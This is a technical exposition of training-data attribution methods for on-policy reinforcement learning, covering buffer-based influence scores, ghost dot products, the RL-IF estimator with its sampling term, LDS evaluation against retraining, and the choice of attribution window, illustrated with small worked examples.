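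Hu and colleagues therefore use a surrogate with a fixed reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ and advantages $\hat A^{\text{ref}}$ estimated for that policy:

$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big]$$

The states and actions come from the reference policy and stay the same when $\theta$ changes. The surrogate rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average actions less likely.

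The surrogate $f^{\text{return}}$ is useful because its gradient is the policy gradient, the expected value of $\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta$, when $\pi_\theta$ equals the reference policy. From that point, a small step that raises the surrogate also raises the expected return, provided that the advantages are correct. Liu and colleagues likewise show that, with exact advantages, the surrogate is a local proxy for changes in expected return. The surrogate's value means little by itself, because a policy can raise it without limit by driving the probability of a single below-average action towards zero, while the expected return barely changes.

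### The buffer as its own test set

In each round $k$, Hu and colleagues use the policy at the start of the round as the reference policy. This policy collected the buffer, so the buffer already contains a sample of the states, actions and advantages that $f^{\text{return}}$ needs. The method uses the same records as both training and test data, and the agent does not have to collect more data.

The full sum over steps has a practical drawback, which is that someone has to train on the buffer first to obtain the parameters at all 320 steps. When Hu and colleagues use the scores to drop harmful records before training, they evaluate both gradients once, at the round's initial parameters:

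$$I_i = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta^{(k)}),\ \nabla_\theta L(\theta^{(k)}, z_i)\big\rangle$$

At that point the policy has not moved, so the probability ratio $\rho$ in the PPO objective is 1 for every record and the clip has no effect. The gradient of record $i$ is then $g_i = \hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$. The gradient of $f^{\text{return}}$, estimated on the buffer's $n$ records, is the mean of these same vectors. The score reduces to

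$$I_i = \langle \bar g, g_i\rangle, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n g_j$$

A record thus scores well if its gradient agrees with the average gradient of the buffer.

This works in the ice example, where a successful move right and a failed move left each have a gradient of +0.25 and together make up nine in ten of the records the policy collects. The lucky move left and the unlucky move right each have a gradient of −0.25. The mean gradient over a large buffer is 0.2, so the common records score +0.05 and the misleading ones −0.05. Each score equals the change in expected return that a gradient step of size 1 on that record would produce. The lucky move is scored as harmful even though its recorded advantage is positive, because the other records give the mean gradient the opposite sign.

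The shortcut loses information about the rest of the round. If a record's action reaches the clipping limit during the second pass over the buffer, the record may contribute nothing to the policy in the remaining eight passes, but its score is the same as if it had kept contributing.

### The ghost dot product

Computing $\langle \bar g, g_i\rangle$ directly requires a separate gradient for every record, and each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters. According to *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), the memory required grows with the batch size multiplied by the number of parameters. Hu and colleagues score batches of 256 responses from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Storing every gradient for one such batch would mean holding about 690 billion numbers in memory.

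They avoid this with the ghost dot product of Wang and colleagues, who adapted it from a technique for private training. Consider one fully connected layer of the network. Record $i$ enters the layer as a vector of inputs $a_i$. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, produces a second vector $b_i$, the gradient of the record's loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the layer's weights is the outer product $a_i \otimes b_i$, a matrix that contains every product of an entry of $a_i$ with an entry of $b_i$. The dot product of two such matrices splits into two small dot products:

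$$\langle a_i\otimes b_i,\ a_j\otimes b_j\rangle = (a_i\cdot a_j)\,(b_i\cdot b_j)$$

For example, let $a_1=(1,2)$, $b_1=(3,1)$, $a_2=(2,0)$ and $b_2=(1,1)$. The two matrices have the entries 3, 1, 6, 2 and 2, 2, 0, 0, and their dot product is $6+2=8$. Multiplying $a_1\cdot a_2=2$ by $b_1\cdot b_2=4$ also gives 8, without forming either matrix.

Adding the results over all layers gives the dot product of the full gradients. Ordinary backpropagation already computes the vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$, so one backward pass is enough for every pair of records in a batch. In a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, the size Hu and colleagues use for most control tasks, each record needs 128 numbers instead of 4,096.

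For text, every token has its own pair of vectors, and the method compares all tokens of one sequence with all tokens of the other. Wang and colleagues calculate that this takes less memory than forming the layer's gradient as long as $2T^2$ is smaller than the number of weights in the layer, where $T$ is the sequence length. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this holds up to about 2,900 tokens.

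In tests with GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found that training with the ghost dot product took about as long as ordinary training and was more than 30 times faster than computing the gradients one by one. Scoring also adds little time to PPO. On six control tasks, Hu and colleagues needed 0.11 to 0.25 seconds to score a buffer, while standard PPO spent 2 to 5 seconds per round on optimization. For the language model, scoring took 2.15 seconds, compared with 86 seconds of optimization in a standard round.

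### When the buffer points the wrong way

One concern is that the test data are no better than the training data. In supervised learning, one judges training examples against clean test examples, but here the target includes the same advantages that make some records harmful. Hu and colleagues reply that errors in individual records matter little because the aggregate signal is reasonably robust. The surrogate is closely aligned with PPO's objective, so if training on the buffer improves the policy, the buffer is also a reliable reference.

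We can test this reply with a buffer of four records. The policy again chooses between left and right with probability 0.5 each, and its one parameter is the log-odds of moving right, which is the better action. Three records have correct advantage estimates. Each is a move right with an advantage of +1, so its gradient is $1\times 0.5=+0.5$. The fourth is a move left whose true advantage is negative but was estimated as +2, so its gradient is $2\times(-0.5)=-1$. The second column of numbers shows what happens when the wrong estimate is +4 instead.

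| | Wrong advantage of +2 | Wrong advantage of +4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of each sound record | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Gradient of the wrong record | −1 | −2 |
| Mean gradient | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Score of each sound record | +0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| Score of the wrong record | −0.125 | +0.25 |
| Sum of the four scores | +0.0625 | +0.0625 |

When the wrong record has an advantage of +2, the sound records determine the direction of the mean gradient, and every score has the correct sign. Dropping the record with the negative score would raise the mean gradient from 0.125 to 0.5. When the advantage is +4, the wrong record outweighs the other three together, and every score has the wrong sign. Removing the records with negative scores would then leave only the wrong record to train on. The signs flip at an advantage of +3, where the mean gradient and all the scores are zero.

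The small size of the buffer does not cause the failure. A buffer with 1,536 sound records and 512 wrong ones gives the same mean gradients and the same scores.

The scores sum to +0.0625 in both cases, although one update improves the policy and the other makes it worse. In general, the scores sum to $n\|\bar g\|^2$, which is never negative, so a buffer scored against itself never appears harmful as a whole. The scores can only show which records disagree with the majority, when each record is weighted by the size of its gradient.

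The reply is therefore sound if, as Hu and colleagues require, the PPO update on the buffer is itself effective. How often this holds depends on the kind of error. Independent errors largely cancel. In a buffer of 2,048 records from the ice, the mean gradient would be 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.003, so chance would almost never reverse it. Errors that many records share do not cancel. For instance, if the value network overrates one region of the environment and $\lambda$ is below 1, every move into that region can receive an inflated advantage. If such errors reverse the expected gradient, a larger buffer would make an update in the wrong direction more likely.

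To test the scores, Hu and colleagues removed the negatively scored records from one round at a time and retrained from the start of that round. This usually gave a higher return than training on the full buffer. In round 9 of the driving task, however, the condition failed. Ordinary PPO got worse in that round, and removing the records scored as harmful lowered the return further. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the signal can become unreliable in such rounds, but argue that the method still brings a net gain over a run as long as PPO's overall trend is upward. That is plausible for a run that is going well, but the scores are least dependable in rounds where performance drops, which is when someone would most want a diagnosis.

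An outside reference avoids the circularity. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* compares each language-model response with the gradient from a validation set of answers that people prefer. If such a set gave a reference gradient of +0.5 in the four-record example, the wrong record would score −1 even with an advantage of +4, and the sound records would score +0.25. However, someone has to provide the answers, and a high score now means that a response moves the policy towards those answers, which may not increase the return.

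The action target does not have this weakness either, since its gradient contains no advantage estimates. If the target is the probability of moving left, its gradient is −0.5. The wrong record, with an advantage of +4, scores +1, and the sound ones score −0.25. These scores are correct, because the wrong record did make moving left more likely, but they don't measure whether moving left was a good idea.

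### Limits of the derivation

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, where each record moves the parameters in proportion to its gradient. Most reinforcement learning now uses the optimizer Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients and carries over momentum from earlier steps. Pruthi and colleagues note that the formula should change for such optimizers, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes TracIn's assumptions of single-example batches and plain gradient descent as unrealistic in practice. Hu and colleagues use gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam, which can distort the scores, and they list the mismatch as a limitation. It can affect only some of their results, because they trained with plain gradient descent on five of the six control tasks and used Adam only for the sixth, a walking robot, and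 for the language model.

Hu and colleagues also concede that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. They attribute this partly to TracIn and mainly to the difficulty of following effects through data that the policy itself collects. The TracIn problem arises even within a single round. TracIn divides up the change that occurred in the actual run, whereas a leave-one-out effect compares that run with one in which every step after the removal starts from different parameters.

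Two identical records with a positive advantage illustrate the difference. Suppose the recorded action has probability 0.30, clipping stops the increase at 0.36, and either record alone would bring the probability to that limit within ten passes. Removing one record changes almost nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect near zero, even though removing both would leave the probability at 0.30. TracIn gives both records a positive score. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage of their method, because together the copies mattered and a leave-one-out effect would miss that. But the score is wrong as an estimate of what deleting one record would do. Liu and colleagues consider the missing counterfactual a defect and define their own score to approximate a leave-one-out effect.

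## Following an experience through later rounds

A local score measures an experience's effect only in the round in which the agent collected it. Liu and colleagues also follow that effect through later rounds, including how it changes the data the agent collects.

Their target quantity, RL-LOO, is the leave-one-out effect of one appearance $z$ of a record in one minibatch. After the removal, the altered policy collects its own rollouts until the end of the attribution window. If $\theta_T$ is the policy at the end of the original run and $\theta_{T,-z}$ the policy at the end of the altered one, then for a target $f$ that should rise,

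$$\text{RL-LOO}(z) = f(\theta_T) - f(\theta_{T,-z})$$

The researchers' earlier workshop paper, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2026), targeted only replay-LOO, which keeps all later buffers as logged. With fixed buffers, the problem is the same as in supervised training on a known sequence of minibatches, so they could use existing methods. They reported a strong correlation between their estimates and the results of retraining on those buffers. The estimator needs a new term when later data can change.

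### Deriving the estimator

RL-IF estimates RL-LOO from the original run, without retraining. It extends SGD-influence, a 2019 method for supervised learning. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined SGD-influence's accuracy in detail.

Let each round have $M$ gradient steps, and let $\theta^{(t)}_j$ be the parameters after step $j$ of round $t$. The policy with parameters $\theta^{(t)}_0$ collects the buffer for that round. Suppose $z$ appears in step $l$ of round $k$. We give it the weight $1-\varepsilon$ in that step, so $\varepsilon = 1$ removes it:

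$$\theta^{(k)}_l(\varepsilon) = \theta^{(k)}_{l-1} - \frac{\eta_k}{b}\Big[\sum_{x \ne z}\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^{(k)}_{l-1},x) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^{(k)}_{l-1},z)\Big]$$

Write $\Delta$ for the derivative of the parameters with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. To first order, it is the distance and direction by which removing $z$ displaces them. Immediately after the step,

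$$\Delta^{(k)}_l = \frac{\eta_k}{b}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^{(k)}_{l-1},z)$$

The original step moved the parameters against this gradient, so leaving $z$ out displaces them along it.

The next gradient step starts from a slightly different point, where the gradient is also slightly different. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the minibatch loss, gives the change in the gradient as $H\Delta$. On unchanged data the displacement therefore becomes

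$$\Delta_j = A_j\,\Delta_{j-1}, \qquad A_j = I - \frac{\eta}{b}H_j$$

Later steps undo part of the displacement where the loss curves upwards, as in a valley, and enlarge it where the loss curves downwards. The clip in PPO has kinks where it has no second derivative, so Liu and colleagues use a version of PPO that replaces the clip with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy in training differs from the one that collected the buffer.

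In later rounds the displacement also changes the data. Gradients do not pass through a single random draw, but the average over many draws changes smoothly with the policy that makes them. If $P(x\mid\beta)$ is the probability of collecting record $x$ with parameters $\beta$, then for any function $g$ of the record

$$\nabla_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(\cdot\mid\beta)}[g(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(\cdot\mid\beta)}\big[g(x)\,\nabla_\beta\log P(x\mid\beta)^\top\big]$$

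Policy-gradient methods use the same identity. With the loss gradient in place of $g$, and the records in the minibatch in place of the expectation, it yields a second matrix:

$$B^{(t)}_j = -\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^{(t)}_{j-1},x)\,\nabla_\theta\log P(x\mid\theta^{(t)}_0)^\top$$

If the displacement makes a record 1% more likely, $B$ adds 1% of the update that this record produces. It acts on the displacement at the start of the round, because the policy at that point collected the buffer. Within a later round, and with the round index left out, the displacement after step $j$ is therefore

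$$\Delta_j = B_j\,\Delta_0 + A_j\,\Delta_{j-1}$$

The term with $A$ is the optimization effect, and the term with $B$ is the sampling effect. Let $C_t$ be the matrix that takes the displacement from the start of round $t$ to its end. The score is then

$$\text{RL-IF}(z) = -\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\; C_T\cdots C_{k+1}\; A^{(k)}_M\cdots A^{(k)}_{l+1}\;\frac{\eta_k}{b}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^{(k)}_{l-1},z)$$

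Liu and colleagues call this version RL-IF-full. Setting every $B$ to zero gives RL-IF-opt, the optimization-only version. Also replacing every $A$ with the identity matrix leaves essentially one term of a TracIn score, since TracIn does not track how later steps change a displacement.

### An example with one parameter

Suppose the policy has one parameter and training updates it once per round, so that $C = A + B$. Removing an experience leaves the parameter 0.2 lower than it would have been. In every later round, $A = 0.7$ and $B = 0.05$.

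| Later rounds | Displacement without the sampling term | Displacement with it | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.140 | −0.150 | 7% |
| 2 | −0.098 | −0.113 | 15% |
| 5 | −0.034 | −0.047 | 41% |
| 10 | −0.006 | −0.011 | 99% |

If the target rises by 1 for each unit of the parameter, the experience scores +0.14 or +0.15 after one round and +0.034 or +0.047 after five. The experience helps, but most of the benefit disappears as later training brings the altered run closer to the original.

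The relative gap keeps growing because each round multiplies the displacement by 0.75 with the sampling term and by 0.70 without it. The absolute gap is largest after three rounds, at about 0.016, and then shrinks as the displacement does. In this example the sampling term never changes the displacement's sign. If $B$ were −0.8, each round would multiply the displacement by −0.1 with the term included, so after one round the two versions would have opposite signs and give opposite answers about whether the experience helped.

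### One backward pass for all the scores

A Hessian has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters. For a small network with 10,000 parameters, that is 100 million entries at every gradient step. RL-IF never needs the matrix itself, only its product with a vector, and

$$H u \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + r u) - \nabla L(\theta)}{r}$$

for a small number $r$, where $L$ is the minibatch loss. Two gradients are enough for an approximate Hessian-vector product, and automatic differentiation can compute it exactly at a similar cost. Multiplying by $B$ is easier still, because $B$ is a sum of products of two vectors.

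Following each displacement forwards would still need a separate calculation for every appearance of every record. Liu and colleagues instead work backwards, which gives the scores for the whole window in one pass. They start with the target gradient, $u = \nabla f(\theta_T)$, and go through the gradient steps in reverse order. At each step, the score for each record in the minibatch is $-\eta/b$ times the dot product of $u$ with that record's gradient. They then multiply $u$ by the transpose of $A$ and move to the step before. They keep a separate running sum of the products with the transpose of $B$ and add it to $u$ when they reach the start of the round.

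The pass requires the parameters and minibatches of every step. Even without the sampling term, it is far slower than computing a local score. In Liu and colleagues' timings on six control tasks, scoring took 54% to 96% as long as the ordinary training updates. For a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, they trained only a small set of added weights and replaced the Hessian with an approximation that needs only simple vector operations.

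### Judging by the policy at the end of the window

The local method uses the policy at the start of the round as its reference. RL-IF uses the policy at the end of the window because it estimates the change in that policy. The gradient of the surrogate target matches the gradient of expected return only at the reference policy, so using a reference from several rounds earlier would start the backward pass with the wrong vector.

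The ice example shows the size of this error. If the policy moves right with probability $p$, its expected return is $0.1 + 0.8p$. Suppose training has raised $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9. The gradient of the return with respect to the log-odds is then $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.072$. A surrogate based on the final policy has this gradient, but one based on the old policy still has a gradient of 0.2, almost three times the correct value. With a single state, the error multiplies all scores by the same factor, but with many states it can also change their ranking, because the old rollouts give weight to states that the final policy rarely visits.

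Liu and colleagues collected one more set of rollouts with the final policy and estimated its advantages with the value network from the same point in training. They compared this reference with two others. One used the policy at the start of the window with its own rollouts, and the other used the final policy with rollouts pooled from the whole window. When they used the scores to filter training data for two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, the final policy with its own rollouts gave the highest final return on both. This is indirect evidence, because the experiment measured returns after filtering and not the accuracy of the scores.

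### A bound on the gap between the two versions

Liu and colleagues prove that the sampling term has only a limited effect on the result under several conditions. The loss must be twice differentiable, and for each record its gradient must have length at most $G$ and its Hessian must have norm at most $\Lambda$. (The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.) The distribution of the data must change smoothly with the policy, and the mean squared length of $\nabla\log P$ must be at most $L_{\max}$. The learning rate must also fall to $\eta_0/(Mh)$ in the $h$-th round after the removal, with $\eta_0\Lambda < 1$.

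Let $A_t$ without a step index be the product of all the $A$ matrices in round $t$. After $n$ later rounds,

$$\big\|C_T\cdots C_{k+1} - A_T\cdots A_{k+1}\big\| \le \big(e^{\alpha}n^{\alpha}-1\big)\,\|A_T\|\cdots\|A_{k+1}\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L_{\max}}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}$$

The factor $e^\alpha n^\alpha - 1$ limits the relative gap. Its value depends heavily on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | 1 later round | 5 later rounds | 100 later rounds |
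|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 2.7 | 15 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 12.6 | 271 |

When the bound is above 1, it allows the sampling term to be larger than everything the optimization-only version includes. For a window of five later rounds, the bound stays below 1 only if $\alpha$ is less than about 0.27.

The bound grows this slowly only because the learning rate falls. With a constant rate, the general bound after $n$ rounds is $(1+\rho)^n - 1$, where $\rho$ limits the gap from one round. If $\rho = 0.1$, the bound is 0.61 after five rounds and about 13,800 after 100.

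Liu and colleagues' measurements show that Ant, one of their main test tasks, violates the theorem's conditions. They found a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 2,400 at a learning rate of 0.0001, which gives a product of 0.24 per gradient step. The theorem requires the total for the first later round to stay below 1, which allows four steps, but their training passes over each buffer 20 times, so a round has at least 20 steps. On HalfCheetah and the grid task FrozenLake, the product is 0.0065, which allows about 150 steps per round.

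The two versions can give opposite signs even when the relative gap is small. This cannot happen with one parameter, because a change of less than 100% cannot turn a positive number negative. With many parameters, the gap in the theorem is a fraction of the largest score that vectors of these lengths could produce, and the actual score can be far smaller if the target gradient is nearly perpendicular to the displacement. If the actual score is a tenth of that maximum, a gap of 0.30 is large enough to reverse its sign.

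A second theorem bounds the error from treating the effect of removal as linear. If the learning rates are small enough and the functions smooth enough, the error in the estimated displacement is at most a constant divided by $M^2b^2$. The proof uses the average update and omits minibatch sampling noise.

### Comparing the scores with retraining

Removing one record from a robot's training data changes the final policy much less than random variation between training runs does. Liu and colleagues therefore remove large groups of records and use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a standard measure in data attribution.

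To compute an LDS, researchers draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data. For each subset they add up the influence scores of its members, which predicts the effect of the subset as a whole. They then retrain, usually several times per subset with different random seeds, and average the results. If $\hat Y_j$ is the prediction for subset $j$ and $Y_j$ the averaged result of retraining,

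$$\text{LDS} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(\hat Y_j),\ \mathrm{rank}(Y_j)\big)$$

This is Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 if the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order and is close to 0 if they contain no information about the order. The usual version in supervised learning involves retraining on each subset, but Liu and colleagues retrain without the subset.

They drew 100 subsets of 4,096 samples for each robot and retrained 32 times per subset, letting the altered policy collect new rollouts. Each run covered two consecutive rounds of KL-regularized PPO. The table shows averages over three random seeds, with standard errors.

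| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF without sampling | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF with sampling | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn on both robots, but all the correlations are low. If predictions and results are roughly jointly normal, an LDS of 0.19 means that the scores rank a random pair of subsets correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lead over TracIn is also uncertain. On Ant it is 0.136, while the standard error of TracIn's result alone is 0.102.

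Part of the problem may be noise in the retrained policies. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that this noise pulls an LDS towards zero. For a Pearson correlation, the measured value is the true one divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $R$ is the number of reruns per subset and $\lambda$ is the variance between reruns on the same data divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports the same pattern in practice, with several methods scoring higher when more reruns were averaged for each subset.

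For a small image classifier, Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43. At that level, the noise remaining after 32 reruns would lower the correlation by only 5%. $\lambda$ would have to be 96 to halve the correlation. A value that high is conceivable in reinforcement learning, where the environment adds its own randomness, but Liu and colleagues do not report $\lambda$. The noise affects every method alike, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

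The optimizer is another likely source of error. Liu and colleagues list Adam as the optimizer for both robots, but the recursion describes plain gradient descent. Deng and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch in supervised training with AdamW, a variant of Adam. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate they tried, predictions from the formula for plain gradient descent had a correlation of 0.48 with the results of actual removals, compared with 0.84 for a formula derived for AdamW. For a language model with about a billion parameters, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.67.

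Even with the correct formula for AdamW, the correlation on a small digit classifier fell from 0.79 to 0.21 when Deng and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.001. The error also grew with the number of steps between the removal and the end of training, so estimates over long attribution windows tend to be less accurate even when the data stay fixed.

### How large is the sampling effect?

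On both robots, adding the sampling term changed the LDS by at most 0.001. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the sampling effect contributes little, so they drop the term when they filter data. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, because in a two-round test a changed policy collects new data only once, and an effect that builds up over many rounds has no time to accumulate. The test also sums the scores of thousands of records, which could hide wrong signs on individual records.

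A more basic difficulty is that $B$ measures only part of the sampling effect. The probability of collecting a record depends on how likely the agent is to reach the state and how likely it is to take the action there. In practice, Liu and colleagues replace $\nabla\log P$ with $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which covers only the action. If removing an experience makes a robot lean forwards and reach states it would otherwise have avoided, the estimator omits that effect. It also omits changes in the value network that alter later advantages.

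PPO also largely cancels the part that $B$ does measure, because its probability ratio has the collecting policy in the denominator. Suppose removing an experience makes the next collecting policy 1% more likely to take some action in a given state. The buffer then contains about 1% more records of that action, but each has about 1% less weight in the update. If the states and advantages are unchanged, the ratio term's average contribution stays the same. The matrix $B$ includes the change in the number of records but not the change in their weight, because the derivation treats the loss as independent of the collecting policy. Similarly, the KL penalty in a real rerun would hold the policy close to the altered collecting policy, while in the recursion it keeps pulling the policy towards the original one.

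The LDS results therefore show that one part of the sampling effect is numerically small on two robots, but not how much the shift in visited states matters. The reruns included that shift, so it may be one reason for the low correlations.

A result in an appendix points the other way. On FrozenLake, Liu and colleagues compared RL-IF scores directly with leave-one-out effects over two rounds, using 256 reruns and new rollouts. The correlation was 0.69 ± 0.04 with the sampling term and 0.46 ± 0.16 without it. TracIn, which ignores later updates, reached 0.54 ± 0.17, so RL-IF without the sampling term did no better than TracIn. The difference between the two versions of RL-IF is about 1.4 standard errors if their errors are independent, so this is only weak evidence.

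Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between FrozenLake and the robots to FrozenLake's lower curvature and higher learning rate. Their diagnostic multiplies the learning rate by $\sqrt{L_{\max}}$ and divides by the curvature. It is about 500 times as large on FrozenLake as on HalfCheetah and 18,000 times as large as on Ant. However, they used plain gradient descent on FrozenLake and Adam on the robots. Adam rescales every step, so its learning rate is not comparable with that of plain gradient descent, and the diagnostic's values on FrozenLake are therefore not comparable with those on the robots.

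Rege's two-armed bandit shows what the sampling term can correct. In the worked version, with a second step size of 1.5, a rewarded second pull gives $A = -0.5$ and $B = 1.5$, and an unrewarded one gives $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, so $A + B = 1$ in both cases. The update in this bandit divides by the learner's current probability, so $A$ already includes the change in weight that PPO leaves out. The following values are averages over the possible second pulls, per unit of log-odds gained in round 1.

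| Step size in round 2 | RL-IF without sampling | RL-IF with sampling | Exact recollection influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.0009 | +0.0055 | +0.0206 |
| 0.15 | +0.0210 | +0.0245 | +0.0245 |
| 0.015 | +0.0246 | +0.0250 | +0.0250 |

At the largest step size, the sampling term corrects the sign but recovers only about a quarter of the influence, because one pull moves the policy so far that a gradient taken at the end point poorly approximates the difference between the possible outcomes. At a step size of 0.15, RL-IF with sampling is almost exact.

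The reversal and the robot results are compatible because Rege proves that a reversal can happen in a problem with very large steps, while Liu and colleagues measured averages in training with small steps. Rege's bound for small steps also loosens as the number of rounds grows, so a sampling effect that is negligible over two rounds could still matter over a hundred.

There is less evidence for longer windows. In another appendix, Liu and colleagues compare RL-IF with leave-one-out retraining over windows of one to five rounds. RL-IF's correlation with retraining is high and declines slowly as the window grows, whereas TracIn does well only for a single round. But they kept the rollouts fixed, which sets the sampling effect to zero. They also filtered data using windows of up to ten rounds, but judged the results by the return of the resulting policy. Their comparisons with reruns that collect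 new data cover at most two rounds.

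## Choosing the attribution window

The attribution window sets how long an experience's effect is counted. It can cover one buffer, several rounds or the full run. Each window measures a different effect, so the results can differ and all be correct.

| Window | Question | Cost | Main assumption | What a score can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One buffer | Did training on this record help in the round that collected it? | A fraction of a second per buffer on control tasks | The buffer's advantages point the right way on average | A claim about one update, such as "this record made braking more likely in round 9" |
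| Several rounds | Did the effect last, fade or reverse over the next few rounds? | Storing every gradient step, and a backward pass that takes at least half as long as training | Effects are roughly linear, and in most uses later data stay as logged | A claim about a nearby later policy |
| Full run | Would the final policy have been worse without this experience? | Many reruns, or a network built for attribution before training starts | There are enough reruns to separate the effect from chance | A claim about the finished policy, usually for a large group of experiences |

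Explaining why return fell in round 9 requires the one-buffer window, while explaining why the finished agent brakes too late requires the full run. Adding up one-buffer scores over the run doesn't give a full-run score, because each one leaves out how later rounds affected the policy change it measures.

### When a short window gets the sign wrong

Liu and colleagues looked for disagreements between short and long windows in LunarLander, a simulated task in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. They removed single samples from training and measured how the effect on the target changed as they lengthened the window. Some samples that steadied the craft appeared harmful over a short window but improved the policy in the long run, while others appeared helpful at first but proved harmful later.

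They also found that local scores tend to overestimate the long-term value of samples from late in an episode. A ranking based on one buffer may therefore give too much weight to the final moments of a landing and too little to the approach that led to them.

The evidence for the reversal is limited. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with two samples, which show that it can happen but not how often. The effects of single records are also small compared with the random variation between reruns. Their target uses the policy at the end of the window as its reference, so a longer window both changes the reference and gives the effect more time to develop, and either could change a score's sign.

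Later learning alone can reverse a score, as a small example shows. An agent starts each attempt by choosing a door. Door A always gives a reward of 0.3. Door B leads to two levers, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing. The policy chooses door B half the time and then pulls the good lever with probability 0.2, so door B is currently worth 0.2 on average. Each round of training raises the probability of pulling the good lever by 0.1 times the probability of choosing door B, because the agent learns about the levers only when it chooses that door.

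Suppose one record raises the probability of door B from 0.50 to 0.51 and later training leaves this change in place. The table gives the record's effect on expected return.

| Later rounds | Later data as logged | Agent collects its own later data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0010 | −0.0010 |
| 1 | −0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| 2 | 0.0000 | +0.0010 |
| 4 | +0.0010 | +0.0030 |
| 10 | +0.0040 | +0.0091 |

A local score rates the record as harmful, which is correct for that round because the record sends the agent to a door it can't yet use well. The record becomes valuable later, once the agent has learned which lever to pull. A short window undervalues any experience like this, including most exploration, which usually lowers return now in exchange for better data later.

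A longer window fixes only part of the problem if the later data stay as logged, because the agent then gets the same practice on the levers with or without the record. The score still turns positive, since door B becomes more valuable in the logged run too, but after ten rounds it captures less than half the benefit. It leaves out the benefit of the extra practice that the record caused. Liu and colleagues' filtering scores omit the sampling term, so they would miss this part with a window of any length.

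The example also suggests a possible reason for the late-episode bias. The agent chooses the door early and the lever late. A record that improves the lever choice raises the return immediately, while the door record takes several rounds to do so. In LunarLander, the bias may also arise because late states depend on how the agent flies the approach. A record about recovering from a tilted descent is useful while the agent often descends at a tilt. Once the agent has learned to stay upright, the record may mainly affect other states through the shared network, and that effect can be harmful.

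Even if the most helpful records by local score come from the last seconds of landings, the agent didn't necessarily learn to land from those seconds.

### Letting the data respond for L rounds

A window can set both how long the altered learner can change its own data and when to evaluate the result. Rege separates the two with a truncation of depth $L$, which limits only the first.

After the occurrence in round $t$, the altered learner collects its own data for $L$ rounds. From then on, the probability of each new experience is the one that the unaltered learner would give it after the same history. The altered learner still trains on all the data up to the final round $T$, and the target is still the final policy. In the notation used earlier for recollection, a continuation $c$ has probability

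$$Q^{\varepsilon,L}(c\mid h)=\prod_{s=t+1}^{t+L}K_s^{\theta_s^{\varepsilon}}(z_s\mid z_{1:s-1})\ \prod_{s=t+L+1}^{T}K_s^{\theta_s}(z_s\mid z_{1:s-1})$$

and the truncated influence is

$$I^{(L)}_t(h)=\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\sum_c Q^{\varepsilon,L}(c\mid h)\,F\big(\theta^{\varepsilon}_{T+1}(h,c)\big)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

This is the expected replay influence at $L=0$ and the full recollection influence at $L=T-t$. Increasing $L$ by one adds one more round's contribution to the correction for shifted data.

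The truncation freezes the law that generates the data, but the data themselves can still change. If the altered learner collected different experiences in the first $L$ rounds, an unaltered learner trained on those experiences would also behave differently afterwards. The truncation keeps this indirect effect and removes only the direct effect of the altered weight on sampling after round $t+L$.

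Stopping the evaluation after $L$ rounds gives a very different number. Suppose an experience raises the parameter of the earlier one-parameter policy by 0.2, with $A=0.7$ and $B=0.05$. Ten rounds remain, and the target rises by 1 per unit of the parameter.

| $L$ | Data respond for $L$ rounds, evaluated after round 10 | Evaluated after $L$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.0056 | +0.2000 |
| 2 | +0.0071 | +0.1125 |
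| 5 | +0.0089 | +0.0475 |
| 10 | +0.0113 | +0.0113 |

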